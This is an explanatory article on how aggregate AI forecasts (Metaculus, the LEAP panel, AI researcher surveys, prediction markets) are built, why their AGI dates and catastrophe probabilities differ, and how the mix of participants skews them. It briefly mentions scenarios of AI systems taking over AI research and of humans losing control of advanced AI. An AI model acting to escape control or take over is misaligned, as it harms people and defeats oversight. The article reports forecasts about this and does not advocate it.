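# Who forecasts AI progress, and how the mix of participants skews the combined predictions

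## What are aggregate AI forecasts, and why do they disagree?

An aggregate forecast combines many people's predictions into one number or date. In artificial intelligence, the two that attract the most attention are the year in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive and the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. AGI means, roughly, AI that matches skilled humans across most mental work, though each organisation that forecasts it sets its own test. Neither AGI nor an AI-caused catastrophe has happened before, so statisticians can't work out the likelihood of either from past cases. The published figures therefore rest on the judgement of researchers, hobbyists, practised forecasters or traders.

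Those figures have long differed. The background text to Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2023) cites a survey in which half of AI researchers saw a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, while a fifth thought the chance wouldn't reach 50% until 2100 or later. In late 2026 the best-known forecast dates are still more than twenty years apart.

### Four ways of collecting predictions

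Anyone can register and answer questions on an open forecasting platform. The main one for AI is Metaculus, where the user Anthony (2020) opened the question on "weakly general AI" in January 2020. Users enter a probability for a yes-or-no question, or spread their probability over a range of years for a question about a date. The site pools the entries, giving recent ones more weight. For a date question, it displays the median, which is the date by which the pooled forecast gives an even chance of the event happening, and the range that holds the middle half of the probability.

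In an expert survey, the organiser invites a chosen group of specialists and counts each reply once. Katja Grace and colleagues ran a much-cited one in 2023 among thousands of people who had recently published AI research. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, reports the survey's central result as a 50% chance that AI will do every task better or more cheaply than humans by 2047.

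Invited panels and tournaments are smaller, and the organiser chooses the members. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 people spent five months forecasting long-term risks, with rewards for accuracy and persuasive argument. The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry. It puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with a top record in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The institute publishes a separate median for each group.

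A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. If a contract pays $1 and trades at 30 cents, people commonly read the price as a 30% probability. Someone who believes the chance is 50% expects to gain 20 cents on each contract and so has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up. Some exchanges use real money and others, such as Manifold, mainly use play money.

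### Medians, means and prices

Suppose five people name 2028, 2030, 2033, 2045 and 2100 as their year for AGI. The median, or middle answer, is 2033, and the mean, or average, is 2047. If the most sceptical person changes 2100 to 2300, the mean rises by forty years to 2087, while the median stays at 2033.

The choice between mean and median affects real figures too. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* is a small market that copies a Metaculus question and settles by the same rules. In April 2026 it showed an expected year of 2036, which is a mean. The Metaculus figure, a median, was 2033 in February and had fallen to 2030 by the middle of the year. Forecasts of this kind have a long tail of late dates, so a mean would be later than a median even if the two crowds held identical views. We can't tell from these two numbers alone how much of the gap comes from comparing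 a mean with a median and how much from differences between the crowds.

A simple median counts each participant once, regardless of how much they know or how sure they are. In a market, a trader who stakes $10,000 on an opinion moves the price further than one who stakes $10, and someone with no money in the market has no influence on the price.

Calibration, one of two common measures of forecast quality, is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million settled questions and contracts from four platforms. The forecasts generally matched the observed rates but were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas.

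The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 80% to something that happened and 30% to something that did not would score 0.065, the average of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. A person who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

Nobody can apply either measure to a forecast of when AGI will arrive until the question is resolved. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

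The organiser of a forecasting question decides what happened and when by applying written rules called resolution criteria, which can be odd. One question in the 2022 tournament depended on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, superforecasters gave that a 1% chance by 2030 and 20.5% by 2050. Superforecasters in the same tournament gave 25% by 2048 on a question with Metaculus' criteria, so the choice of criteria made little difference in this case.

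### The dates in late 2026

Metaculus has two main AGI questions, one on "general AI" and one on "weakly general AI", which sets a lower bar. The newest reading of the "general AI" question, from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, was taken after 10 November 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports LEAP's dates, which come from a survey in April and May.

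The AI Futures Project, a small research group, combines several mathematical models with its own judgement in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Unlike the crowd forecasts, this is the shared view of six authors, but it is included here because people quote it alongside the crowd figures.

| Source | Milestone | When people answered | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
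| Metaculus, about 1,800 users | "Weakly general AI" | Mid-2026 | 3 September 2027 |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 users | "General AI" | Mid-2026 | 8 November 2030 |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 users | "General AI" | After 10 November 2026 | 15 April 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP experts | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | April–May 2026 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP superforecasters | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | April–May 2026 | 2047 |
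| Lifland and colleagues, six authors | Superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | During 2027 |

Some of this spread comes from people answering at different times. In 2020, the Metaculus forecast date for general AI was fifty years away. By February 2026, it was 2033. 80,000 Hours notes that this was two years later than the date had been a year before. The date then moved about three years earlier in nine months.

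Then in November METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues call this the biggest influence on their new date. Three months earlier Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, describes many others revising their dates in response. The LEAP panellists had given their forecasts half a year before any of this.

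### Different finish lines

The forecasts disagree mainly because their organisers ask about different things. Lifland and colleagues say a superhuman AI researcher exists when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. This definition covers one occupation inside one company, and their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

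Metaculus defines "general AI" as a single unified system that, among other things, has general robotic abilities and can pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which human judges converse by text, image and sound and try to identify the machine. 80,000 Hours criticise this definition as too strict in some ways and too lenient in others. Robotics lags behind other parts of AI, so the bar may be too high for anyone who cares about remote work or research. But the criteria leave out long, self-directed projects and original scientific insight, so a system could pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

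LEAP's definition covers only non-physical work. In every primarily non-physical occupation, a commercially available AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A system could replace AI researchers well before it met this test in law, accounting and the other occupations.

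The 2023 survey of AI researchers best shows how much definitions alone can change a forecast, because its answers came from one pool of people at one time. The median date for "high-level machine intelligence", machines that outperform humans at every task, was 2047. For "full automation of labor" it was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap to the fact that full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability. 80,000 Hours argues that occupations are bundles of tasks, so respondents may not have thought the questions through. Under either explanation, a change of wording moved the date by more than the difference between the Metaculus and LEAP forecasts. Sarma and colleagues add that even with the definition fixed, a question's framing can shift answers by ten to fifteen years.

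Probabilities of catastrophe have the same problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave 2% by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A Metaculus question on whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI stood at 1% in mid-2026, with 168 forecasters. These numbers can all be right, since they concern different events, conditions and periods.

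### A conditional date, settled by vote

LEAP's 2050 date also needs adjusting before it can be compared with the others, because it assumes that AGI will exist before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked experts for the probability of that, and the median answer was 80%. It then asked them for the year, supposing that AGI did arrive by then. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. In the same way, the experts' conditional 25% point, 2039, becomes 20%, and their 75% point, 2065, becomes 60%. An overall even chance falls in the late 2050s, so the gap between LEAP and Metaculus is wider than the headline dates suggest. These figures are approximate, because the product of two medians need not equal the median of everyone's products.

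LEAP will count AGI as having arrived when more than half of its panellists agree that it exists. Each panellist therefore has to predict both when AI will meet the definition and when most of the panel will be ready to say so. Given the same evidence, a panel with many sceptics would take longer to agree than one with many enthusiasts, so the mix of panellists affects the official arrival date as well as the forecast.

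The institute itself misinterpreted answers to this kind of question in 2025. Its report on the first LEAP surveys stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" AI scenario by 2030. But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists, at the end of 2030, would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of events. A predicted share of the panel is not the probability of the scenario, just as a pollster who expects a candidate to take 55% of the vote may think victory almost certain.

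Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the mistake. In December 2025, titotal worked through the consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. An expert might give rapid progress a 23% chance, and think the panel's most common pick has a 90% chance of being "rapid" if progress really is rapid and a 20% chance if it is not. By these estimates, the chance that "rapid" wins the vote is 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%.

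The share the expert should predict is different again. Suppose the expert expects 49 of the 57 panellists to choose "rapid" if progress is fast and 13 if it isn't. LEAP scored answers by squared error, so the best answer is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, which is a little over a third of the panel. Under absolute error, the best answer would be 13 people, the likelier result. A 23% belief therefore leads to several correct answers, depending on the question and the scoring rule, and few people work that out in the middle of a long survey. At least one panellist, the superforecaster David Mathers, admitted to misreading the question.

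The institute corrected the text, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to pick "rapid". It defended asking about a vote because researchers can score such a prediction, whereas people may still dispute in 2030 whether progress was rapid, and because it trusts the panel as a whole more than any single member. titotal accepted the case for scoreable questions but proposed also asking experts directly how likely rapid progress is. The dispute concerned one question out of 18, but it was one of the few about AI progress in general, and there is now no way to find out which question respondents thought they were answering. The institute's 2026 AGI question is clearer because it asks for a probability outright, though this is still the probability that the panel will vote a certain way.

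### What wording leaves unexplained

Lifland and colleagues also forecast a broader milestone, which allows a fairer comparison between the two ends of the table: AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. This requires at least as much ability as LEAP's definition. They give it a 35–65% chance before 2028, while LEAP's experts, after the correction above, give their own milestone about a 20% chance by 2039. LEAP's conditions on cost, commercial release and a panel vote could plausibly add a few years to its date, and the panellists might have given an earlier date if they had seen METR's November estimate. These differences are unlikely to explain a gap of a decade or more.

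Within LEAP, where everyone answered the same question in the same weeks, the median expert and the median superforecaster gave answers only three years apart. The big gap is between the panel and six people who work full-time on short timelines. Sarma and colleagues also conclude that definitions explain some of the disagreement but leave a substantial part unexplained. They add that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions, which makes it harder to attribute the rest to profession.

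## Who answers AI surveys and forecasting questions?

Differences in wording explain only part of the disagreement between AI forecasts, so it also matters who answered. Participants in an aggregate forecast were either invited by an organiser or found the site themselves. They thought the task was worth their time and, if it ran for months, kept coming back. Each of these steps filters who takes part, and the result is the forecast's participant composition, meaning the participants' mix of jobs, beliefs, communities and ages. The selection gap is the difference between that mix and the population that readers take it to represent, such as "AI researchers" or "experts".

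### Open platforms

Anyone can join Metaculus, so its forecasters are the people who choose to take part. They come because the subject interests them and because they enjoy earning points and a ranking. Occasionally they can also win money, such as the $2,500 in prizes for a set of questions about 2025 that Vox journalists wrote with the site.

In March 2023, the site's artificial intelligence category held 199 questions. The average question had 105 forecasters and 200 predictions, so forecasters revised their answers about once on average. The two AGI questions draw more than fifteen times as many people, but the question about extinction after AGI is closer to the average.

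The hundred or so people also change from question to question. Metaculus reviewed 64 settled yes-or-no questions about AI and counted 10,497 forecasts by 2,052 users. That is about five forecasts per person, including revisions, so the average participant answered at most about five of the questions. Because the site gives recent forecasts more weight, people who update theirs also count for more than people who answer only once.

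Nobody appears to have published the age, sex, occupation or politics of the people behind the Metaculus AI dates. *Sharing Metaculus Community Survey Results* (christian, 2023) reports findings from a survey of the site's users, but a survey of users in general can't describe the hundred who answered a particular question. Such surveys are also rare. In *ChristianWilliams's Shortform*, ChristianWilliams invited people to take the site's first in nearly three years. The invitation appeared on the Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss how to keep advanced AI under human control, and it was open to people who only read forecasts as well as those who make them. Respondents recruited there will be more familiar with arguments about AI risk than the average user. The choice of venue suggests some overlap between Metaculus and the AI safety community, but the size of that overlap is unknown.

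Some experienced users complain that Metaculus' scoring rewards quick forecasts on many questions over careful work on a few. One of them, who ranked tenth on a leaderboard that weighs volume heavily, said in 2022 that he gave the site's AI forecasts little weight for this reason. He guessed, without data, that fewer than 20% of the people forecasting on AI there had done as much work as reading one long report on the subject by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Careless answers do little harm to a median if they err in different directions. They do more harm if hurried users copy the displayed forecast, because the crowd then contains fewer independent opinions than its size suggests. Scoring also makes a low probability the safe answer on questions about human extinction because, as users joke, nobody will be around to lose points if the world ends.

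*Survey Results Pt. 4*, an informal survey by plasmabloggin, covers about 150 users of Manifold, the play-money market. Democrats outnumbered Republicans by even more than plasmabloggin had expected, and the sex ratio was more lopsided than another user's earlier survey had suggested.

Manifold users' answers to Newcomb's problem, a philosophical puzzle, also suggest that many of them come from the rationalist community, an online movement interested in probability, clear reasoning and the dangers of AI. In the puzzle, you can take a closed box alone, or the closed box plus an open one that holds $1,000. A highly reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted you would take only that one, and nothing if it predicted you would take both. Professional philosophers are split, with slightly more favoring both boxes. Among the Manifold users, 129 chose the closed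 box alone, 13 chose both and 11 were undecided. Taking one box is also the usual answer on LessWrong, a forum central to the rationalist community. Asked what happens after death, nine respondents expected a superintelligence or other advanced technology to resurrect them, and eight expected heaven or hell.

These respondents chose to take part, and they had an unusual reason to do so. Because plasmabloggin had opened markets on the survey's results, anyone who had bet on a result could make it more likely by answering the survey.

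A larger survey covers a related group, readers of the rationalist blog Astral Codex Ten. According to *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, its respondents in 2025 were 87.8% male and had an average age of 37.6, compared with 44.6% and 50 in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. If Manifold draws heavily on the same community, its users probably have a similar profile, though nobody has shown this directly.

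Despite the overlap, Manifold isn't a poll of rationalists or of effective altruists, whose movement looks for the most effective ways to do good and often treats AI risk as a priority. *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, an essay by a user who had visited the site about 400 days in a row, describes it as a weird form of social media and objects to reading its prices as the collective opinion of either movement.

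### Surveys of AI researchers

Early survey organisers mostly polled whoever came to their conferences. One group questioned 21 participants at a 2009 meeting on artificial general intelligence. In 2011 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom collected 35 answers at a conference on machine intelligence, a response rate of 41%.

Müller and Bostrom (2016) report a broader survey in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013 they sent four groups a short questionnaire, followed by two reminders. The last two columns of the table show how much each group's share changed between the invitation list and the answers.

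| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Share of invitations | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 16% | 25% |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 | 65% | 20% | 42% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 10% | 46% | 15% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 18% | 17% |

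Müller had organised the philosophy conference, and he and Bostrom had organised or hosted the AGI meetings. Their email gave their names and mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence. They point out that people who had attended these events knew who was asking, that most of the others probably did not, and that the response rates reflect this. As a result, the attendees gave 68% of the answers, although they had received only 36% of the invitations.

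The largest group of respondents came from the AGI conferences, whose participants believed that researchers should pursue general intelligence directly. This group's median estimate for when there would be an even chance of human-level AI was 2040, the same as the survey's overall median. The other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050. Anyone who belonged to two groups answered once but was counted in both.

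Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed published researchers instead of conference audiences. They invited everyone who had published in certain leading venues during the previous year. In 2022 they used the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML and received 738 responses. In October 2023 they added three more conferences and a journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 responses to that survey, 15% of the people contacted.

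This method reaches far beyond the organisers' circle, but it still counts only people who publish as experts. Engineers whose employers keep their work secret are missing unless they also write papers. A doctoral student with one accepted paper counts as much as the head of a laboratory. Grace and colleagues caution that they know of no unusual forecasting skill among their respondents, who are experts in AI research.

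The team gave most questions to a random subset of participants to keep the survey short, so most results come from fewer people than the total suggests. The 2047 date for machines that outperform humans at every task came from 1,714 people, and the 2116 date for full automation of labour came from 774. The smaller samples make these answers less precise, but random selection does not bias the results.

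When the paper came out in January 2024, headlines reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Only a minority of the researchers surveyed had replied, and 5% was their median answer to three differently worded questions, each answered by between 655 and about 2,700 people. A fourth wording, about humans failing to control advanced AI, had a median of 10% among 661 people. The questions also covered outcomes other than extinction, such as permanent and severe disempowerment.

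The 2023 results were still in use in early 2026, when Sarma and colleagues treated that edition as the most recent large survey of experts. Grace had written in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that she had run the survey again in 2024 and that results were coming soon. The 2023 respondents answered less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and many have probably changed their minds since.

Smaller surveys can target narrower groups, but the organiser's contacts then matter more. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses (10%). Most of the people on the list were NeurIPS authors. Field added around 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn connections, and safety researchers who had taken part in the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, where he was based. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the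 fellowship.

Field's breakdown by job gives 66.3% academics, 16.3% industry staff, 9.3% safety researchers and 8.1% others. These percentages can't come from 111 people, but they exactly match 57, 14, 8 and 7 people out of 86. The average scores for safety researchers are all whole numbers divided by seven, so they seem to come from seven people, most of them probably from one fellowship. Seven people are too few to represent a profession, so the differences between professions in this survey can only suggest ideas.

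### Testing for non-response bias

About 85% of the researchers whom Grace's team contacted in 2023 did not take part, which is normal for a survey of this kind. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, with lower rates for longer mailing lists. The expected response rate for a list of more than 20,000 people, like theirs, is about 10%. But the sample could still be biased if the people who didn't respond would have given different answers.

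In the journal version of their paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that most of the groups they could compare responded at similar rates. Researchers from the four venues added in 2023 held similar opinions to those from the original two, so adding venues doesn't seem to have changed the result. In the FAQ, Grace argues against the suspicion that the survey attracted people who already worried about AI. The invitation was vague about the content, so interest in extinction gave people little reason to accept. Whether people recognised the organisers seems to have made little difference, and safety researchers were a small fraction of the sample.

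These arguments make a large bias less likely, and checking people's backgrounds is worthwhile because opinions vary with background. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia, for example, expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than everyone else. But the team could compare response rates only by characteristics it knew for people who never replied, and those did not include opinions about AI. Grace and colleagues also found that participants who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher probabilities of catastrophe. A sample could match the field by country, sex and career stage and still contain too many of these people.

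The results depend heavily on the people who did not answer. In the 2023 survey, 15% of those contacted responded, and 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. If only 20% of non-respondents would have said the same, the figure for everyone contacted would be 0.15 × 38% + 0.85 × 20%, or about 23%. If non-respondents were more worried than respondents, it would be above 38%. Without any assumptions about non-respondents, the survey data are consistent with any share from 6% to 91%, though the extremes are implausible.

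On the Effective Altruism Forum, one critic of the survey complained that the paper should have given the response rate at the start. The preprint's abstract omits the rate, which appears only in a late section on limitations. Defenders replied that critics had not estimated the size of the bias, and that policymakers with a great deal at stake would still rather have an imperfect survey than none. Readers do need the response rate to interpret the headline result. An unknown bias doesn't make the data worthless, but it does make small differences between this survey and other forecasts hard to interpret.

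A better test would be to choose a few hundred non-respondents at random, follow up until nearly all of them answer, and compare their views with those of the original respondents. Two hundred answers would be enough to estimate, to within about seven percentage points, the share of worried researchers among the majority who did not respond.

### Invited panels

The Forecasting Research Institute chooses its panellists individually and publishes what kinds of people they are. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the full report on the first surveys of the panel, known as LEAP, presents the panel as a way to map the full range of expert and public views. At launch, the panel had 339 experts in four groups, plus superforecasters and members of the public.

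| LEAP group | Members at launch | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 41 professors, 30 of them at top-20 institutions |
| Industry staff | 76 | 20 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
| Economists | 68 | 54 professors; 30 of the 68 came from top-50 institutions |
| Policy and think-tank staff | 119 | Brookings, RAND, Epoch AI, AI Now, Carnegie and others |
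| Superforecasters | 60 | People with accurate records in geopolitical tournaments |
| General public | About 1,400 | Mostly engaged participants in earlier research |

Policy staff supply 35% of the opinions in a median over all the experts, and employees of the five leading AI companies supply 6%. Nobody can say whether those proportions are right, because there is no official register of AI experts. Sarma and colleagues think LEAP partly addresses the selection bias of ordinary expert surveys. They also think AI forecasting in general draws on too few disciplines, and would like more econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology to take part.

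LEAP members answer monthly surveys for three years and explain their reasoning. By the end of the third survey they had written 1.7 million words, an average of at least 900 per person. This workload discourages the quick guesses that critics see on Metaculus, but it also favours people with time and a strong interest in AI. LEAP's AGI dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's eighth survey, which followed rounds on robotics, economics, security and AI research. Members still on the panel by then had probably become better informed about AI than a typical person in their profession.

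Membership counts do not show how many people declined an invitation, but a recent survey on the economic effects of AI, which used similar groups and compared its results with LEAP's, gives some idea. Its organisers sent about 2,200 invitations to staff at AI companies, and the final sample contained 27 industry professionals. Another 594 invitations to think-tank researchers produced 24 participants. The true response rates were higher than these numbers imply, because some people were on more than one list and the organisers later excluded some respondents, but they were probably still well below the 15% that Grace's team achieved. LEAP's response rate may have been higher or lower, but the "industry professionals" on such a panel are likely to be the few willing to spend hours on forecasts.

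The organisers of the economic survey found superforecasters through contacts from earlier projects. Of the 38 in the final sample, 95% were men, compared with about 70% of the industry and policy groups. Only people who enter forecasting tournaments can become superforecasters, so any imbalance among the entrants carries over to the sample.

LEAP's public group also has a selection gap, because it consists of engaged research participants. The institute gives more weight to answers from under-represented groups so that the sample resembles the United States population. This can correct for having too few older people, for example, but not for the absence of people who ignore surveys and have barely thought about AI. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2025) describes a different way to compare the public with experts, using a nationally representative sample of American adults and a separate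 sample of AI experts.

The institute's earlier project, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, recruited its experts partly from groups that already worried about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. The organisers contacted research laboratories, academic departments and organisations working on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, a third settled disagreements, and the organisers offered places to those with the most relevant backgrounds.

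The 169 participants included 80 experts. Of these, 32 specialised in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and 9 in climate, and the other 15 studied long-run risks in general. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

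Attending a meetup is a weak sign of membership, and the published percentages cover all 80 experts, so they don't show how many of the 32 AI specialists had such ties. It makes sense to ask people who have studied a risk to forecast it, but people who expect catastrophe are more likely to devote their careers to preventing it, so selecting for experience also selects for concern. The experts in this tournament gave higher probabilities of an AI catastrophe than the superforecasters did, and the difference could be due to knowledge, prior concern or both.

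Some panels are so small that one member can noticeably affect the results. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to speed up sharply once AI could match top human researchers. Each specialist made up 12.5% of the specialist group.

Other organisers don't try to survey a cross-section. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers people at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only event that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field. One commenter pointed out that the category "AI safety leaders" selects for high concern about AI. The survey is useful evidence of what the movement's leaders believe, but it doesn't represent the views of AI experts in general.

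Organisers can also shape the crowd through the questions they choose. The AI Digest, an online publication, runs an annual forecasting survey that is open to anyone. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* explains that the survey helps to track something like the worldview of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research, progress surges and the risks to humanity grow. Questions built around that scenario will appeal more to people who find it plausible, or at least worth arguing about, than to people who think it far-fetched. Nobody records how many of the sceptics look at the questions and decide not to answer.

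## How much do groups of forecasters differ about AI?

An unrepresentative group of forecasters skews the combined prediction only if the missing people would have answered differently. Researchers have measured gaps ranging from almost nothing between expert professions to a factor of eight between AI specialists and superforecasters on the chance that AI will cause human extinction.

### Professions

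The four expert groups in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) answered the same questions. The first three surveys, in 2025, included 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower number clearly meant faster AI progress. Comparing all six pairs of groups on each forecast gave 408 comparisons. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the two groups differed significantly at the 5% level in 32 of them (7.8%).

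If the professions held identical views, about 20 of the 408 comparisons would still be significant by chance. The extra 12 are weak evidence of real differences because the same people answered every question, so one group that happened to contain a few more optimists could produce several significant results.

Groups of 68 to 119 people are too small to reliably reveal modest gaps, though. When LEAP's organisers paired random experts with random members of the public, the expert predicted faster progress about 58 times in 100 and the member of the public 42 times, a gap of 16 points. A test on two professions with 76 people each would detect a gap of that size only roughly 40% of the time. Even so, if the professions differed that much in every test, about 160 results would have been significant, but only 32 were. Gaps between professions therefore can't generally be as large as the gap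 between experts and the public, although smaller ones may exist.

This result doesn't fit the popular idea that economists doubt AI progress and AI company staff expect a lot of it. Only 20 of the industry group's 76 members came from the leading laboratories, and its forecasts might have been different with more of them. The heads of those laboratories have publicly forecast much faster change. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The median LEAP expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by the end of 2030. Chief executives have reasons to impress investors and recruits, so their statements aren't strictly comparable with survey answers.

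Forecasts do differ between professions when forecasters have to assume rapid progress. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour. Participants forecast the growth of the US economy first with no assumption about AI, then under three scenarios, including a "rapid" one in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

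| Group | Median forecast of annual growth, 2045–49 | The same, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy staff | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

With no assumption about AI progress, the AI staff forecast annual economic growth half a percentage point higher than the economists do. If progress is rapid, the gap is 1.8 points. The AI staff forecast 5.3% growth, which would double the economy in about 13 years, and the economists forecast 3.5%, which would take 20. Economists gave the rapid scenario only a 14% chance on average, so their views about it have little effect on their overall forecast. The two groups' overall forecasts can therefore be close even if they disagree sharply about the scenario that most worries policymakers.

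### Superforecasters and the public

The American public generally expected less AI progress than the experts did. In LEAP's first three surveys, the public predicted significantly less progress in 71% of the 68 forecasts and significantly more in 21%, with no significant difference in the remaining 9%. The median expert expected people to use generative AI in 18% of US working hours in 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%. The public sometimes predicted more progress than the experts in the near term. For example, the public expected AI-discovered drugs to supply 2.5% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2027 and 15% in 2040, while the experts expected 1.6% and 25%.

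Careless answers could explain some of this, so the organisers split the public into people who had forecast well in earlier studies and people who had forecast badly. Neither group systematically expected more progress than the other.

Superforecasters were closer to the experts than the public was. Their forecasts did not differ significantly from the experts' in 69% of cases, and were lower in 26% and higher in 4%. These percentages exaggerate the contrast with the public, because the panel had about 1,400 members of the public and only 60 superforecasters, so a much smaller gap was enough to make the public's answers significantly different. For example, an 8.5-point gap between experts and the public on a forecast about driverless cars was significant, but a 14-point gap between experts and superforecasters on one about drugs was not. By the pairing measure, the average gap with experts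 was 16 points for the public and about 10 for superforecasters.

The superforecasters also differed sharply from the other groups on some questions. They expected driverless cars to provide 8% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, compared with 20% for the experts and 12% for the public. But they expected AI-discovered drugs to supply 45% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, far more than either group did.

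By spring 2026, most of the gap between experts and superforecasters had closed. Their median dates for AGI were three years apart, and both groups gave an 80% chance that it would arrive before 2100. The two groups and the public also forecast when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

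LEAP asked its panellists twice, nine months apart, to forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The gap between experts and superforecasters halved, while the gap between experts and the public grew. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that superforecasters had underestimated recent progress by more than AI experts had, which may be why the superforecasters' average rose more.

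Many members of the public seem to expect AI to have smaller effects, good or bad, than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's next survey, the median member of the public gave a 35% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, while the median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. But only 42% of the public expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters.

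Experts and the public can give similar forecasts when expertise in AI is little help. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025) asked 582 researchers who had published in leading AI venues and a representative sample of 825 American adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive and feel things from its own point of view. Philosophers and neuroscientists have not agreed on how to detect this, so knowing how to build AI systems gives a researcher little advantage. The median year given for an even chance was 2050 in both groups, and their overall forecasts did not differ significantly. However, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that it would never happen, compared with 25% for the median member of the public.

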